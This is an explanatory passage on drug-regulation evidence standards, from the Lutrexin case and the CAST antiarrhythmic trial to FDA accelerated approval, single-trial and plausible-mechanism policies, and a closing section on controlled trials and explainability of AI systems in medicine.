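The other important case began with Lutrexin, a drug for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. When Hynson, Westcott & Dunning applied to sell it, the FDA told the company that its studies were not controlled well enough to support its claims. The agency allowed the sale anyway, because the 1938 law let it judge only safety. During the later review, the company submitted a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel was not satisfied, and the FDA withdrew approval without a hearing.

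In June 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the drug industry and approved the FDA's general method. The agency could refuse a hearing when a company offered no evidence that met the standard on its face. Giving every company a full hearing could have made the review of several thousand drugs take decades. Hynson still won its own case, because the Court decided it had offered enough evidence to get a hearing on Lutrexin.

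A drug did not count as "new", and so did not need approval, if experts generally recognized it as safe and effective. The Court also held that this recognition must itself rest on substantial evidence, so a company could not avoid controlled studies just by showing that experts agreed with it.

### The doctor's judgment

In January 1969 an Upjohn vice president wrote to doctors that the FDA was violating "the physician's right to prescribe". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but many doctors shared the concern. A trial measures a drug's average effect, while a doctor knows the patient's history and can change the treatment if it fails. Doctors who had used Panalba for years without trouble did not see why a committee in Washington should overrule them.

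Supporters of the law replied that a doctor cannot learn from individual patients whether a drug works. Charles May, a professor of pediatrics, had told Kefauver's subcommittee that doctors' collected impressions had sustained their faith in leeches for hundreds of years. Louis Goodman, who co-wrote a standard pharmacology textbook, said that "the individual practicing doctor cannot be the judge".

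They also doubted that doctors formed their own views of new drugs. Companies introduced about 400 new drugs a year and spent about $5,000 per doctor on promotion. The American Medical Association's drug council had long called fixed combinations "irrational", yet the association's journal kept running advertisements for them. In 1969 the journal refused to print a warning from the heads of the five panels, and the New England Journal of Medicine published it.

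Withdrawing Panalba arguably left doctors with more control over treatment. The capsule fixed the ratio of the two antibiotics, so a doctor who wanted to give more tetracycline had to give more novobiocin too. A doctor who still thought a patient needed both could prescribe them separately, although the new label for novobiocin discouraged it.

That reply does not work for a drug with a single ingredient. If the FDA withdraws one that was helping a few patients, their doctors may have nothing similar to prescribe. The FDA's defense is then that neither the doctors nor the patients could reliably tell that the drug was helping.

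## The antiarrhythmic drug trial and the dispute over mechanistic evidence

In the late 1980s, American doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to many heart attack survivors. Survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found that patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. People who argue about the value of mechanistic evidence have cited the case ever since, though it settles only part of their dispute.

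### Why doctors expected the drugs to work

A premature ventricular beat is an early extra beat that starts in one of the heart's lower chambers. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with frequent extra beats after a heart attack had a fourfold higher death rate. Doctors thought a badly timed extra beat might set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping blood. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes in community and hospital-based participants*, doctors then treated extra beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped.

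Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal that makes heart muscle contract. They suppressed extra beats better than older drugs, and patients tolerated them better. A pilot study of about 500 patients confirmed that they suppressed extra beats and found no major toxicity.

The FDA approved flecainide and encainide because they suppressed arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms), although nobody had shown that they reduced deaths. Flecainide went on sale in 1986 and encainide in 1987. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that the labels covered immediately life-threatening arrhythmias. They also covered less severe arrhythmias with symptoms, if the doctor thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Having fewer extra beats may in itself benefit a patient troubled by palpitations, but it helps a patient without symptoms only if it leads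 to a longer life.

The labels did not cover patients without symptoms, but doctors prescribed the drugs to them anyway. Advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' known tendency to cause new arrhythmias. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

The FDA's outside advisers were willing to support wider use than the labels allowed. In November 1988 they voted 8–0 to recommend a similar drug, indecainide, for uses that included chronic benign extra beats, according to Pink Sheet's *LILLY's DECABID (INDECAINIDE) SHOULD BE APPROVED*, a trade news report. One adviser praised the evidence that the drug reduced palpitations and improved patients' quality of life.

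### How CAST chose its patients

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency, sponsored CAST, which began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients were eligible if they had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour with few or no symptoms, and had hearts that pumped less strongly than normal.

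The investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients could enter the main trial only if a drug eliminated at least 80% of their extra beats and 90% of their runs of rapid beats. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients, double-blind, to stay on that drug or switch to a matching placebo. According to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 patients met these thresholds, 75% of those recruited.

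This selection gave the theory its best chance, because if the drugs failed to save lives, failure to suppress the extra beats could not be the reason. The selection also excluded anyone who died or reacted badly during the first days of treatment, so the main trial may have understated the harm.

The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients and chose a one-tailed test, which can show a benefit but cannot distinguish a harmful drug from a useless one. The trial's independent safety board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm, although DeMets and Friedman say its members did not expect to need that boundary.

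### The early stop

The board saw its first results in September 1988, which labeled the groups only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The board chose not to learn which group was taking the drugs, because 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial. The FDA's advisers, who did not know these figures, voted for indecainide about two months later.

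In hindsight, 3 deaths against 19 had crossed the boundary for harm. But clinics were slow to report deaths, and the complete count for that date was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the evidence of harm would have weakened as the missing reports arrived.

The gap then widened. By the board's meeting in April 1989, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The board stopped that part of the trial. The final report, published in 1991, gave these results after an average of ten months:

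| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| From causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Patients revived after an arrest | 7 | 1 |

The deaths numbered 56 among patients on the drugs and 25 among those on placebo. The totals of 63 and 26 that writers often give as deaths include the eight people whom doctors revived, as the detailed table reprinted by DeMets and Friedman shows. On either count, the drugs more than doubled the rate. They caused about one additional death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated.

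The investigators could not explain the deaths. Doctors knew that these drugs could disturb the heart's rhythm, but the excess deaths continued throughout the trial, which Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, saw as a challenge to traditional ideas about how such drugs cause arrhythmias. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, proposed that the drugs became more dangerous when part of the heart ran short of blood. That would fit another of the trial's results, that 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

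Moricizine remained in the trial because it was pharmacologically different and early results slightly favored it. For this second stage, CAST-II, the investigators sought patients more likely to develop serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo. The board had stopped the trial in July 1991, when the count was 15 to 3 and the trial was unlikely to find a long-term benefit.

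### Why nobody had noticed

Drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, but Pratt and Moye report that the data showed no sign of the danger. An individual doctor was even less likely to notice it. Among 20 patients like those in CAST, a doctor would expect about 1.7 deaths or cardiac arrests in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. Heart attack survivors often die suddenly, so one additional death would not have seemed unusual.

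Patient selection could also make a harmful drug look helpful. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (1991) compared patients randomized to placebo with those who survived the first stage but never entered the main trial. The rate of death or cardiac arrest with resuscitation was 4% in the placebo group and 8.5% in the others, who were older and had weaker hearts. A doctor who kept giving the drugs to patients whose extra beats had disappeared would probably have seen those patients outlive the rest and credited the drugs.

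Estimates of the national death toll are disputed. In *Deadly Medicine* (1995), the journalist Thomas Moore claimed that drugs of this kind had killed as many Americans as a war. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as CAST's patients, there would have been nearly 10,000 additional deaths or cardiac arrests in ten months. But many users had other conditions, and their risk may have been different.

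In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997), Anderson, Pratt and colleagues tested Moore's claim against national death rates from coronary disease. The rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise while the drugs were popular, and the team concluded that the data excluded 6,000 to 25,000 additional deaths a year. Pratt had chaired the FDA's advisory committee, so he was partly defending a process he had helped run. The team also found that the new drugs had not expanded the market, which suggests that they largely replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also killing patients, the switch might have left the national rate unchanged, and the test would have missed deaths caused by the new drugs.

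### How surrogate endpoints fail

Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, use CAST as their classic example of an unreliable surrogate. Under criteria developed by the statistician Ross Prentice, a surrogate must correlate with the outcome that matters and capture the treatment's whole net effect on it. If extra heartbeats met these criteria, two patients with equally few of them would face the same risk of death, whether or not a drug had suppressed the beats.

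Fleming and DeMets describe several ways that relying on a surrogate can go wrong. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease without helping to cause the outcome, as extra beats may simply indicate a damaged heart. The disease may also kill in ways that don't involve the surrogate. A treatment can work without changing the surrogate much. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. Finally, a drug may have unintended effects that outweigh the intended one.

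CAST cannot tell these explanations apart. Suppose that suppressing extra beats lowers the risk of death by b percentage points, while the drug's other effects raise it by h. The trial measured only the difference:

h − b ≈ 4.8 points

The drugs' other effects added 4.8 percentage points to the death rate if suppressing extra beats did nothing, or 6.8 points if it prevented 2 deaths in every 100 patients. CAST therefore showed that suppressing extra beats with these drugs raised the death rate, but not that extra beats are harmless. Patients on placebo who had more extra beats did not have a clearly higher death rate, which is some evidence that the beats were only a sign of disease. However, the patients on placebo were unusually healthy.

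Other surrogates have had mixed records, as Fleming and DeMets report:

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quinidine for atrial fibrillation | Normal rhythm at one year in 50%, against 25% without it | Deaths rose from 0.8% to 2.9% |
| Milrinone for heart failure | The heart pumped more blood | 29% died, against 23% on placebo |
| Diet and various drugs for cholesterol (50 trials) | Cholesterol fell 10% | Deaths from all causes rose 1% |
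| Simvastatin for cholesterol | Cholesterol fell 25% | Deaths from all causes fell 30% |

The two rows on cholesterol show that a surrogate can mislead for one treatment and predict correctly for another. Fleming and DeMets also worried that calcium channel blockers, which regulators had accepted because they lowered blood pressure, might be causing heart attacks. ALLHAT, a randomized trial of more than 33,000 people, was published in 2002. It found that one of these drugs prevented heart attacks about as well as an older diuretic, though more patients taking the calcium channel blocker developed heart failure.

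Industry funding may help explain why researchers relied on measuring extra beats for so long. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that drug companies can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. Companies funded heart researchers who already believed in measuring extra beats. The funding helped these researchers publish more and gain influence, so their method spread.

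### Evidence-based medicine and the incomplete chain

The evidence-based medicine movement wants doctors to base treatment on systematic clinical research. Its 1992 manifesto, *Evidence-Based Medicine*, said that a "pathophysiologic rationale", an argument from how the body works, is not a sufficient basis for treatment. In 2011 the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine placed mechanism-based reasoning in the lowest of its five levels of evidence.

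CAST supports this ranking as a guide to deciding whether a treatment works. Doctors had a plausible mechanism and could watch the drugs suppress extra beats in each patient, yet they were wrong about whether the drugs prevented or caused deaths. But one case cannot show how often such reasoning fails. The reasoning was also only partly mechanistic because it relied on the observed link between extra beats and death, so CAST is as much a warning about observational correlations as about mechanisms.

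The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who worked on the 2011 ranking, is more permissive in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011). He accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence if the chain from treatment to outcome has no serious gaps and if it accounts for the body's complexity, including other effects that could cancel the benefit. The case for encainide and flecainide failed this test before CAST began. Nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats prevented fatal rhythms, and nobody knew the net effect of the drugs, which were already labeled as able to make arrhythmias worse.

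CAST therefore fits Howick's view well, but it also shows how rarely a new drug could meet his standard. Doctors underestimated one harmful effect they knew about, and they could not have listed effects that nobody had discovered. For a drug that slightly changes the risk of a common event, a large trial is usually the only way to learn the net effect. Howick's test is more useful for rejecting a weak argument from mechanism than for approving a drug without a trial.

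### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause and effect are correlated and evidence of a mechanism connecting them.

Following this thesis would have prevented the mistake that CAST exposed. Doctors knew that the drugs were associated with fewer extra beats, and that fewer extra beats were associated with longer life. This gave them a proposed mechanism, but they had no evidence that the drugs themselves were associated with longer life.

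In April 1989 the safety board, the FDA and the manufacturers accepted within days that the drugs were killing patients, although nobody could explain how. This is harder to reconcile with the thesis. Howick's critics and defenders can agree that more patients would have died if the drugs' use had continued until someone found an explanation.

Williamson offers a reply in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (2019), where he argues that researchers need evidence that some suitable mechanism exists but may not need its details. A good enough randomized trial can supply that evidence by ruling out other explanations for the correlation. Doctors also already knew that drugs of this type could cause arrhythmias. This reply saves the thesis, but a regulator who accepted it would seldom have to ask a company for anything beyond convincing trials.

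The thesis has more force when a trial's result seems impossible. In *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes in patients with bloodstream infection*, Leibovici (2001) randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients into two groups and had someone pray for one group years after the patients had left the hospital. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Few doctors concluded that prayer can change the past, because everything they knew about causes made chance a better explanation. CAST doesn't bear on this point, because it was already plausible that a heart drug could disturb the heart.

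### What randomization added

In *Why There's No Cause to Randomize* (2007), John Worrall argues that defenders of randomization overstate its special power. Any single random division may leave the groups unequal in some unknown way. He thinks its main practical benefit is to stop doctors from choosing who gets the treatment, and that investigators can prevent this by other means.

CAST gives Worrall's critics a good practical example. The planners had expected 11% of patients to die suddenly over three years, or about 3% in ten months, which would have meant about 22 of the first 730 patients on encainide or flecainide. There were 33 deaths and cardiac arrests, 50% more than expected, which doctors could have attributed to chance or to sicker patients. But only 1.2% of the randomized placebo group died or had a cardiac arrest, so the real increase was more than threefold.

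Pratt and Moye point out that CAST's placebo patients died of arrhythmia about as rarely as heart attack survivors in earlier trials who had no ventricular arrhythmia. Before CAST, nobody would have thought to compare treated patients with such a low-risk group, so investigators who relied on past patients for the comparison would have missed much of the harm.

Worrall's argument in principle still holds. Researchers could have used a hidden, unbiased method other than chance to divide the patients who passed the first stage, and they would probably have found the same danger. The companies' data on 3,000 patients did not reveal it, but the data may have lacked a suitable comparison group, so they are weak evidence about randomization itself.

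### Taking the result to other patients

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie distinguish between showing that a treatment worked somewhere and predicting that it will work here. A treatment's effect depends on other conditions, which they call support factors, and trials don't usually identify them. The same problem applies to harm. CAST showed that encainide and flecainide increased deaths in one group of heart attack survivors, and doctors then had to decide whether the result applied to other patients and other drugs.

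The FDA applied the result to similar drugs. Pink Sheet's *LILLY DECABID AND KNOLL RYTHMOL USE SHOULD BE LIMITED TO LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS* reports that in October 1989, less than a year after endorsing indecainide, the agency's advisers voted 7–3 to restrict it and propafenone to life-threatening arrhythmias. CAST had not tested either drug, but Robert Temple of the FDA said there was not enough data to rule out results like CAST's.

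Regulators were thus willing to restrict a drug because it worked like a dangerous one, although similarity to a good drug would not have proved that it helped. This makes sense when a safer treatment is available or patients can do without one. Makers of other antiarrhythmic drugs, however, wrote to doctors suggesting that their products suited CAST's patients. The advisers wanted labels to say that no antiarrhythmic drug had been shown to reduce deaths. They later had more reason for caution when moricizine also proved unsafe, despite its different pharmacology.

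Flecainide is still in use, while encainide and moricizine have left the market. Doctors prescribe flecainide mainly for arrhythmias that begin above the lower chambers, in people without serious heart damage. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison of 236 such patients on flecainide with 154 patients at a specialist clinic. Six-year survival did not differ significantly between the groups, and the paper concludes that CAST's result does not extend to such patients. That conclusion is too strong for a nonrandomized comparison of fewer than 400 people. The case for flecainide also rests on the belief that the danger comes from damaged or blood-starved heart muscle, which these patients lack.

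*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors are now too cautious with the drug. They avoid it in people with thickened heart walls, diseases of the heart muscle or stable coronary disease, though CAST did not test it in those groups. That complaint is fair, but a lack of evidence does not make the drug safe. If Greenberg and colleagues were right about blood shortage, patients with coronary disease have good reason to avoid flecainide even while they are stable, because a new blockage could suddenly make it dangerous.

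## Approvals that rest partly on mechanism

Three years after CAST discredited one surrogate endpoint, the FDA set up a formal procedure for approving drugs based on others. Since then, it has also accepted that a well-understood mechanism can help a company win approval with one pivotal trial instead of two, and it has proposed allowing treatments made for a few patients onto the market without a randomized trial. The 1962 standard of substantial evidence still applies, so a company needs at least one controlled study in people.

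### Accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The agency can approve such a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a later trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

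Many trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as a surrogate for ordinary approval. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has no such record, so officials judge it partly by what scientists know about the disease. Companies still need substantial evidence, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). In practice, they need controlled evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, but only a reasonable scientific case that the change will help patients.

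The leukemia drug imatinib is the usual success story. Chronic myeloid leukemia comes from a fused gene that makes an overactive enzyme, and imatinib blocks that enzyme. The FDA approved it in 2001 because patients' blood counts improved. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) cite a later fall in deaths in American cancer statistics and Swedish data showing that life expectancy recovered. Martin Makary was head of the FDA at the time of the paper, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biologics. Their figures show that officials were right about imatinib, but these weren't available in 2001, when officials had to judge the mechanism and the blood counts.

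### Aducanumab

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Many researchers think amyloid starts the disease, partly because people who inherit certain mutations that affect amyloid develop Alzheimer's early. Biogen's antibody aducanumab removes the plaques.

Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of the disease. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE the high dose did not help. About a third of high-dose patients developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

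In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the advisers to vote on that argument, and three of them resigned.

The approval relied heavily on the amyloid theory, because the drug had removed plaques in both trials but patients had done better in only one. Biogen's defenders answered that fewer patients in ENGAGE had received the full high dose. This explanation may be right, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and testing it would have required another trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen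 announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The company said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

Amyloid removal has since gained some support as a treatment. In a trial of 1,795 patients, a similar antibody called lecanemab slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale, and the FDA gave it ordinary approval in 2023. Another antibody, gantenerumab, also removed amyloid but failed in two large trials. The theory may be partly right, but any benefit is so small that only a large controlled trial can show which antibodies provide it.

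Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and can withdraw a drug more quickly if the company does not finish the trial. In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FDA also prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests this could be an early sign that the FDA is becoming less willing to rely on surrogates.

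### One trial and confirmatory evidence

Since 1997 the drug law has let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled study together with "confirmatory evidence", a term the law does not define. In September 2023 the agency issued a draft guidance describing what could count. The list in *FDA issues draft Guidance on Confirmatory Evidence of Clinical Trials* includes animal data, evidence from other drugs in the same class, and mechanistic evidence, such as results from test-tube experiments.

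BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for all new drugs. They argued that the FDA had asked for two trials when scientists understood much less biology. A second trial protects patients well if companies are testing inert substances, but companies now choose drugs for their effects on known targets and can check those effects in patients.

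The FDA may still require more trials if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", if the endpoint is a surrogate, or if the first trial has a weakness. A company that cannot explain how its drug works could therefore have to run more trials than one that can. Metformin, for example, might have needed a second trial under this policy even if its first had been excellent.

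Makary had earlier told STAT News that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. He was right, provided the FDA holds the single trial to the same risk of passing a useless drug as two trials, 1 in 1,600. Under that standard, a working drug with a 64% chance of passing both of two equal trials would have about a 77% chance of passing one trial with the same total number of patients. The FDA has not set a general threshold for how strong a single trial's result must be.

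Mechanistic evidence can make up some of the difference by changing which drugs reach the trial. If half of the drugs that companies test work, instead of one in ten, the share of useless drugs among those that pass one trial falls from about 22% to 3%. A sound understanding of mechanism could plausibly produce that improvement. But if officials believe that half the drugs work when only 5% do, about 37% of the drugs that pass will be useless. The policy therefore depends on how often drugs with a convincing mechanism have helped patients, which officials can learn only from outcome evidence.

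The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 uses the same reasoning. If scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well, the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial. The draft describes three main ways to support one trial:

- **Strong confirmatory evidence:** this generally comes from controlled trials of the same drug in a related disease, or of similar drugs. Officials consider how closely the mechanisms match.
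- **A highly persuasive trial:** if the trial shows a large benefit on an outcome such as death, early research on the drug may be enough to confirm it.
- **Mechanistic evidence:** the FDA may accept this where it judges flexibility appropriate, considering how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Scientists must understand the disease well, and the company must show that the drug directly targets a major cause. The FDA's example is a disease that results from a defect in a single gene or enzyme.

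The third condition is stricter than the February article, which listed "mechanistic science" as one possible kind of confirmation without limiting it to such diseases. Amyloid removal would probably not meet this condition, because scientists still disagree about how far amyloid accounts for Alzheimer's disease.

A second trial also provides more patients in whom to look for harm. In the draft, the FDA warns that a trial large enough to show benefit may be too small or too short to show safety. A company may then need a bigger trial or another one.

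### Changes of leadership

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials objected to how Makary and Prasad had developed and announced the one-trial policy. Makary and Prasad had published it in a medical journal before revising the agency's guidance. Two anonymous FDA sources told STAT News that Makary's push for the policy had contributed to top drug regulator Richard Pazdur's decision to retire.

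Prasad left at the end of April 2026, and Makary resigned about two weeks later. Their successors kept the policy the two had written and issued the June draft. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that the new directors have returned to announcing policies as drafts open for comment. But the agency still has no permanent head. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November, and CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that Sara Brenner will replace Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner.

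The FDA still listed the June document as a draft in late August, and comments on it closed on September 22. Even final guidance does not bind the agency. A new commissioner could return to asking for two trials without action by Congress, because the 1997 law allows but does not require the FDA to accept one trial.

### A treatment made for one infant

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. Without it, ammonia builds up and damages the brain, and about half of infants with the severe form die early. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment to correct one of his mutations and packed the editor into fatty particles that travel to the liver. The FDA cleared its use within a week of their application.

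KJ received three doses between February and April 2025. Musunuru and colleagues report in *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (2025) that he could then eat more protein and needed half as much of the drug that removes nitrogen from his blood. The doctors did not biopsy his liver, which would have been risky, so they had no direct proof that the editor had corrected his cells.

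No randomized trial could have tested this treatment, because it was designed for one child's mutation and there was nobody to put in a control group. Doctors can test some drugs in a single patient by alternating the drug with a placebo and seeing whether the symptoms change, but this edit is permanent. They also could not easily have justified leaving an infant untreated to see what happened.

Doctors must instead rely on historical controls, which are more useful when the disease is predictable. If half of untreated infants survive, five treated infants in a row would survive by chance about 3% of the time. If only 1 untreated infant in 100 improves, a single improvement is stronger evidence than those five survivals. KJ's survival alone therefore proved little. His tolerance of protein was more informative, although the doctors who controlled his diet and drugs knew he had been treated.

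### The plausible mechanism framework

Prasad and Makary proposed a route to approval for such treatments in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, published in November 2025 with KJ's case as its model. The FDA followed with a draft guidance in February 2026. The agency had dropped the word "pathway", and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the draft creates no new legal standard. It describes how a company could meet the existing one with very few patients. The press release from the FDA gives five criteria:

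- Scientists have identified the specific abnormality that causes the disease.
- The treatment targets that cause or a biological step close to it.
- Doctors know well what happens to untreated patients.
- The company confirms that the treatment reached or edited its target.
- For ordinary approval, patients improve, or the course of their disease does. A biomarker can take the place of this only if it is already established as a predictor of benefit.

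The fifth criterion still requires evidence of outcomes. According to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026), the main evidence would come from the first study in humans, which could compare patients' condition before and after treatment. The results must be strong enough to rule out chance.

The framework relies most on mechanism after the first approval. Editors for different mutations in the same gene may share nearly all their parts, so a company could test several versions in one trial. The FDA might then let it add versions for mutations that no patient in the trial had. The shared parts make this reasonable, but each version needs a new guide to direct the editor to its target, and a new guide may cause the editor to cut or alter DNA somewhere unexpected. Laboratory tests can detect such errors before treatment, but may miss some.

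Companies would have to keep collecting data on safety and effectiveness after approval. In their 2025 article, Prasad and Makary wanted these data to show whether the benefit lasts, whether unintended edits appear, how treated children develop and whether unexpected harms emerge. Separate FDA guidance recommends following patients for up to 15 years after gene editing. Follow-up is needed because even if none of 20 treated patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 15%.

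The framework was still a draft in June 2026. The FDA, under its new directors, has meanwhile announced further plans to speed up personalized gene therapies. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug center, said the framework could also apply to common diseases that meet its criteria. Ropes & Gray found it unclear which common diseases would qualify, since companies can usually run randomized trials for them.

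### How often plausible mechanisms fail

Nearly every drug that enters human trials has a plausible mechanism, and about nine in ten never reach the market. Some fail for commercial reasons or because of side effects, but many do not work. Prasad's own research also supports the critics. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), he and his colleagues examined 363 journal articles that tested established medical practices and found that 146 (40%) contradicted the practice. Researchers may be more likely to test practices they already doubt, so the share across medicine could be lower.

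Even when the genetic cause of a disease is known, a drug that acts on it as intended may not help patients. Huntington's disease comes from a fault in a single gene, which makes a harmful form of the protein huntingtin. Roche's drug tominersen lowered huntingtin levels in patients' spinal fluid, but in a trial of 791 people, patients given the most frequent doses did worse than those on placebo. In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because treated boys made a shortened version of the protein they lacked. A later randomized trial missed its main endpoint, and in 2025 two teenagers died of liver failure after treatment.

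Defenders reply that some mechanisms deserve more trust than others. Minikel and colleagues, in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), found that drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Tominersen lowered the normal form of huntingtin as well as the harmful one, so it did not simply correct the fault. On the one-trial policy, Prasad and Makary add that the FDA approved ineffective and unsafe drugs even when it asked for two trials.

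The defenders have the better argument for a disease like KJ's, because no randomized trial is available, the untreated course is often grim, and a treatment that works may produce a change too large to have another plausible explanation. Their argument is much weaker for a slow or variable disease. Huntington's patients decline over many years, so without a placebo group doctors might not have noticed that tominersen was making some of them worse.

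Drug companies have the opposite complaint, that the FDA promises flexibility and then refuses to use it. Ropes & Gray notes that while officials were praising small trials without randomized controls, the agency rejected several rare-disease treatments backed by such trials and asked for randomized ones. Decisions may also depend on who is in charge. The FDA twice rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment under Prasad, then approved it in August 2026, four months after he left.

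## Controlled trials of AI systems

Researchers have begun to test artificial intelligence the way the MRC tested streptomycin, by randomly assigning who gets it. In two such trials, AI helped people much less than experts had predicted. But both trials measured what people achieved with AI, and a regulator would also need to know what a model does when it acts on its own.

### Medicine as a precedent

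Developers train most modern AI systems on data instead of programming each step, and they often cannot say why a system gave a particular answer. Some medical ethicists argue that doctors may use such systems anyway, because doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they still cannot explain how lithium steadies patients' moods after half a century of use. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing theories that were false. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. On this view, a hospital puts patients at risk if it rejects the more accurate of two systems because its doctors cannot follow that system's reasoning.

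The argument applies only if hospitals use a system solely for the task on which it was tested and keep checking it afterwards. The tests should also compare the system with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

A system that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the task matters. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But using the same predictions to decide who could go home might have killed people. An explanation of the system's reasoning could have revealed the danger early, while a trial of sending patients home would have revealed it only by harming some of them.

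Other ethicists reply that an accurate system may still fail to help patients if doctors misread its answers or don't trust them. That is a good reason for trials to count patients' recoveries instead of the system's correct answers, since recoveries depend on both the system and the doctors using it.

The legal scholar Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, accepts the comparison with drugs but draws a warning from it. His example is modafinil, a wakefulness drug whose label says its mechanism is unknown. People who use an answer without an explanation take on what he calls intellectual debt. The explanation may come later, as it did for aspirin, or never. He thinks a single such debt is often worth having, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

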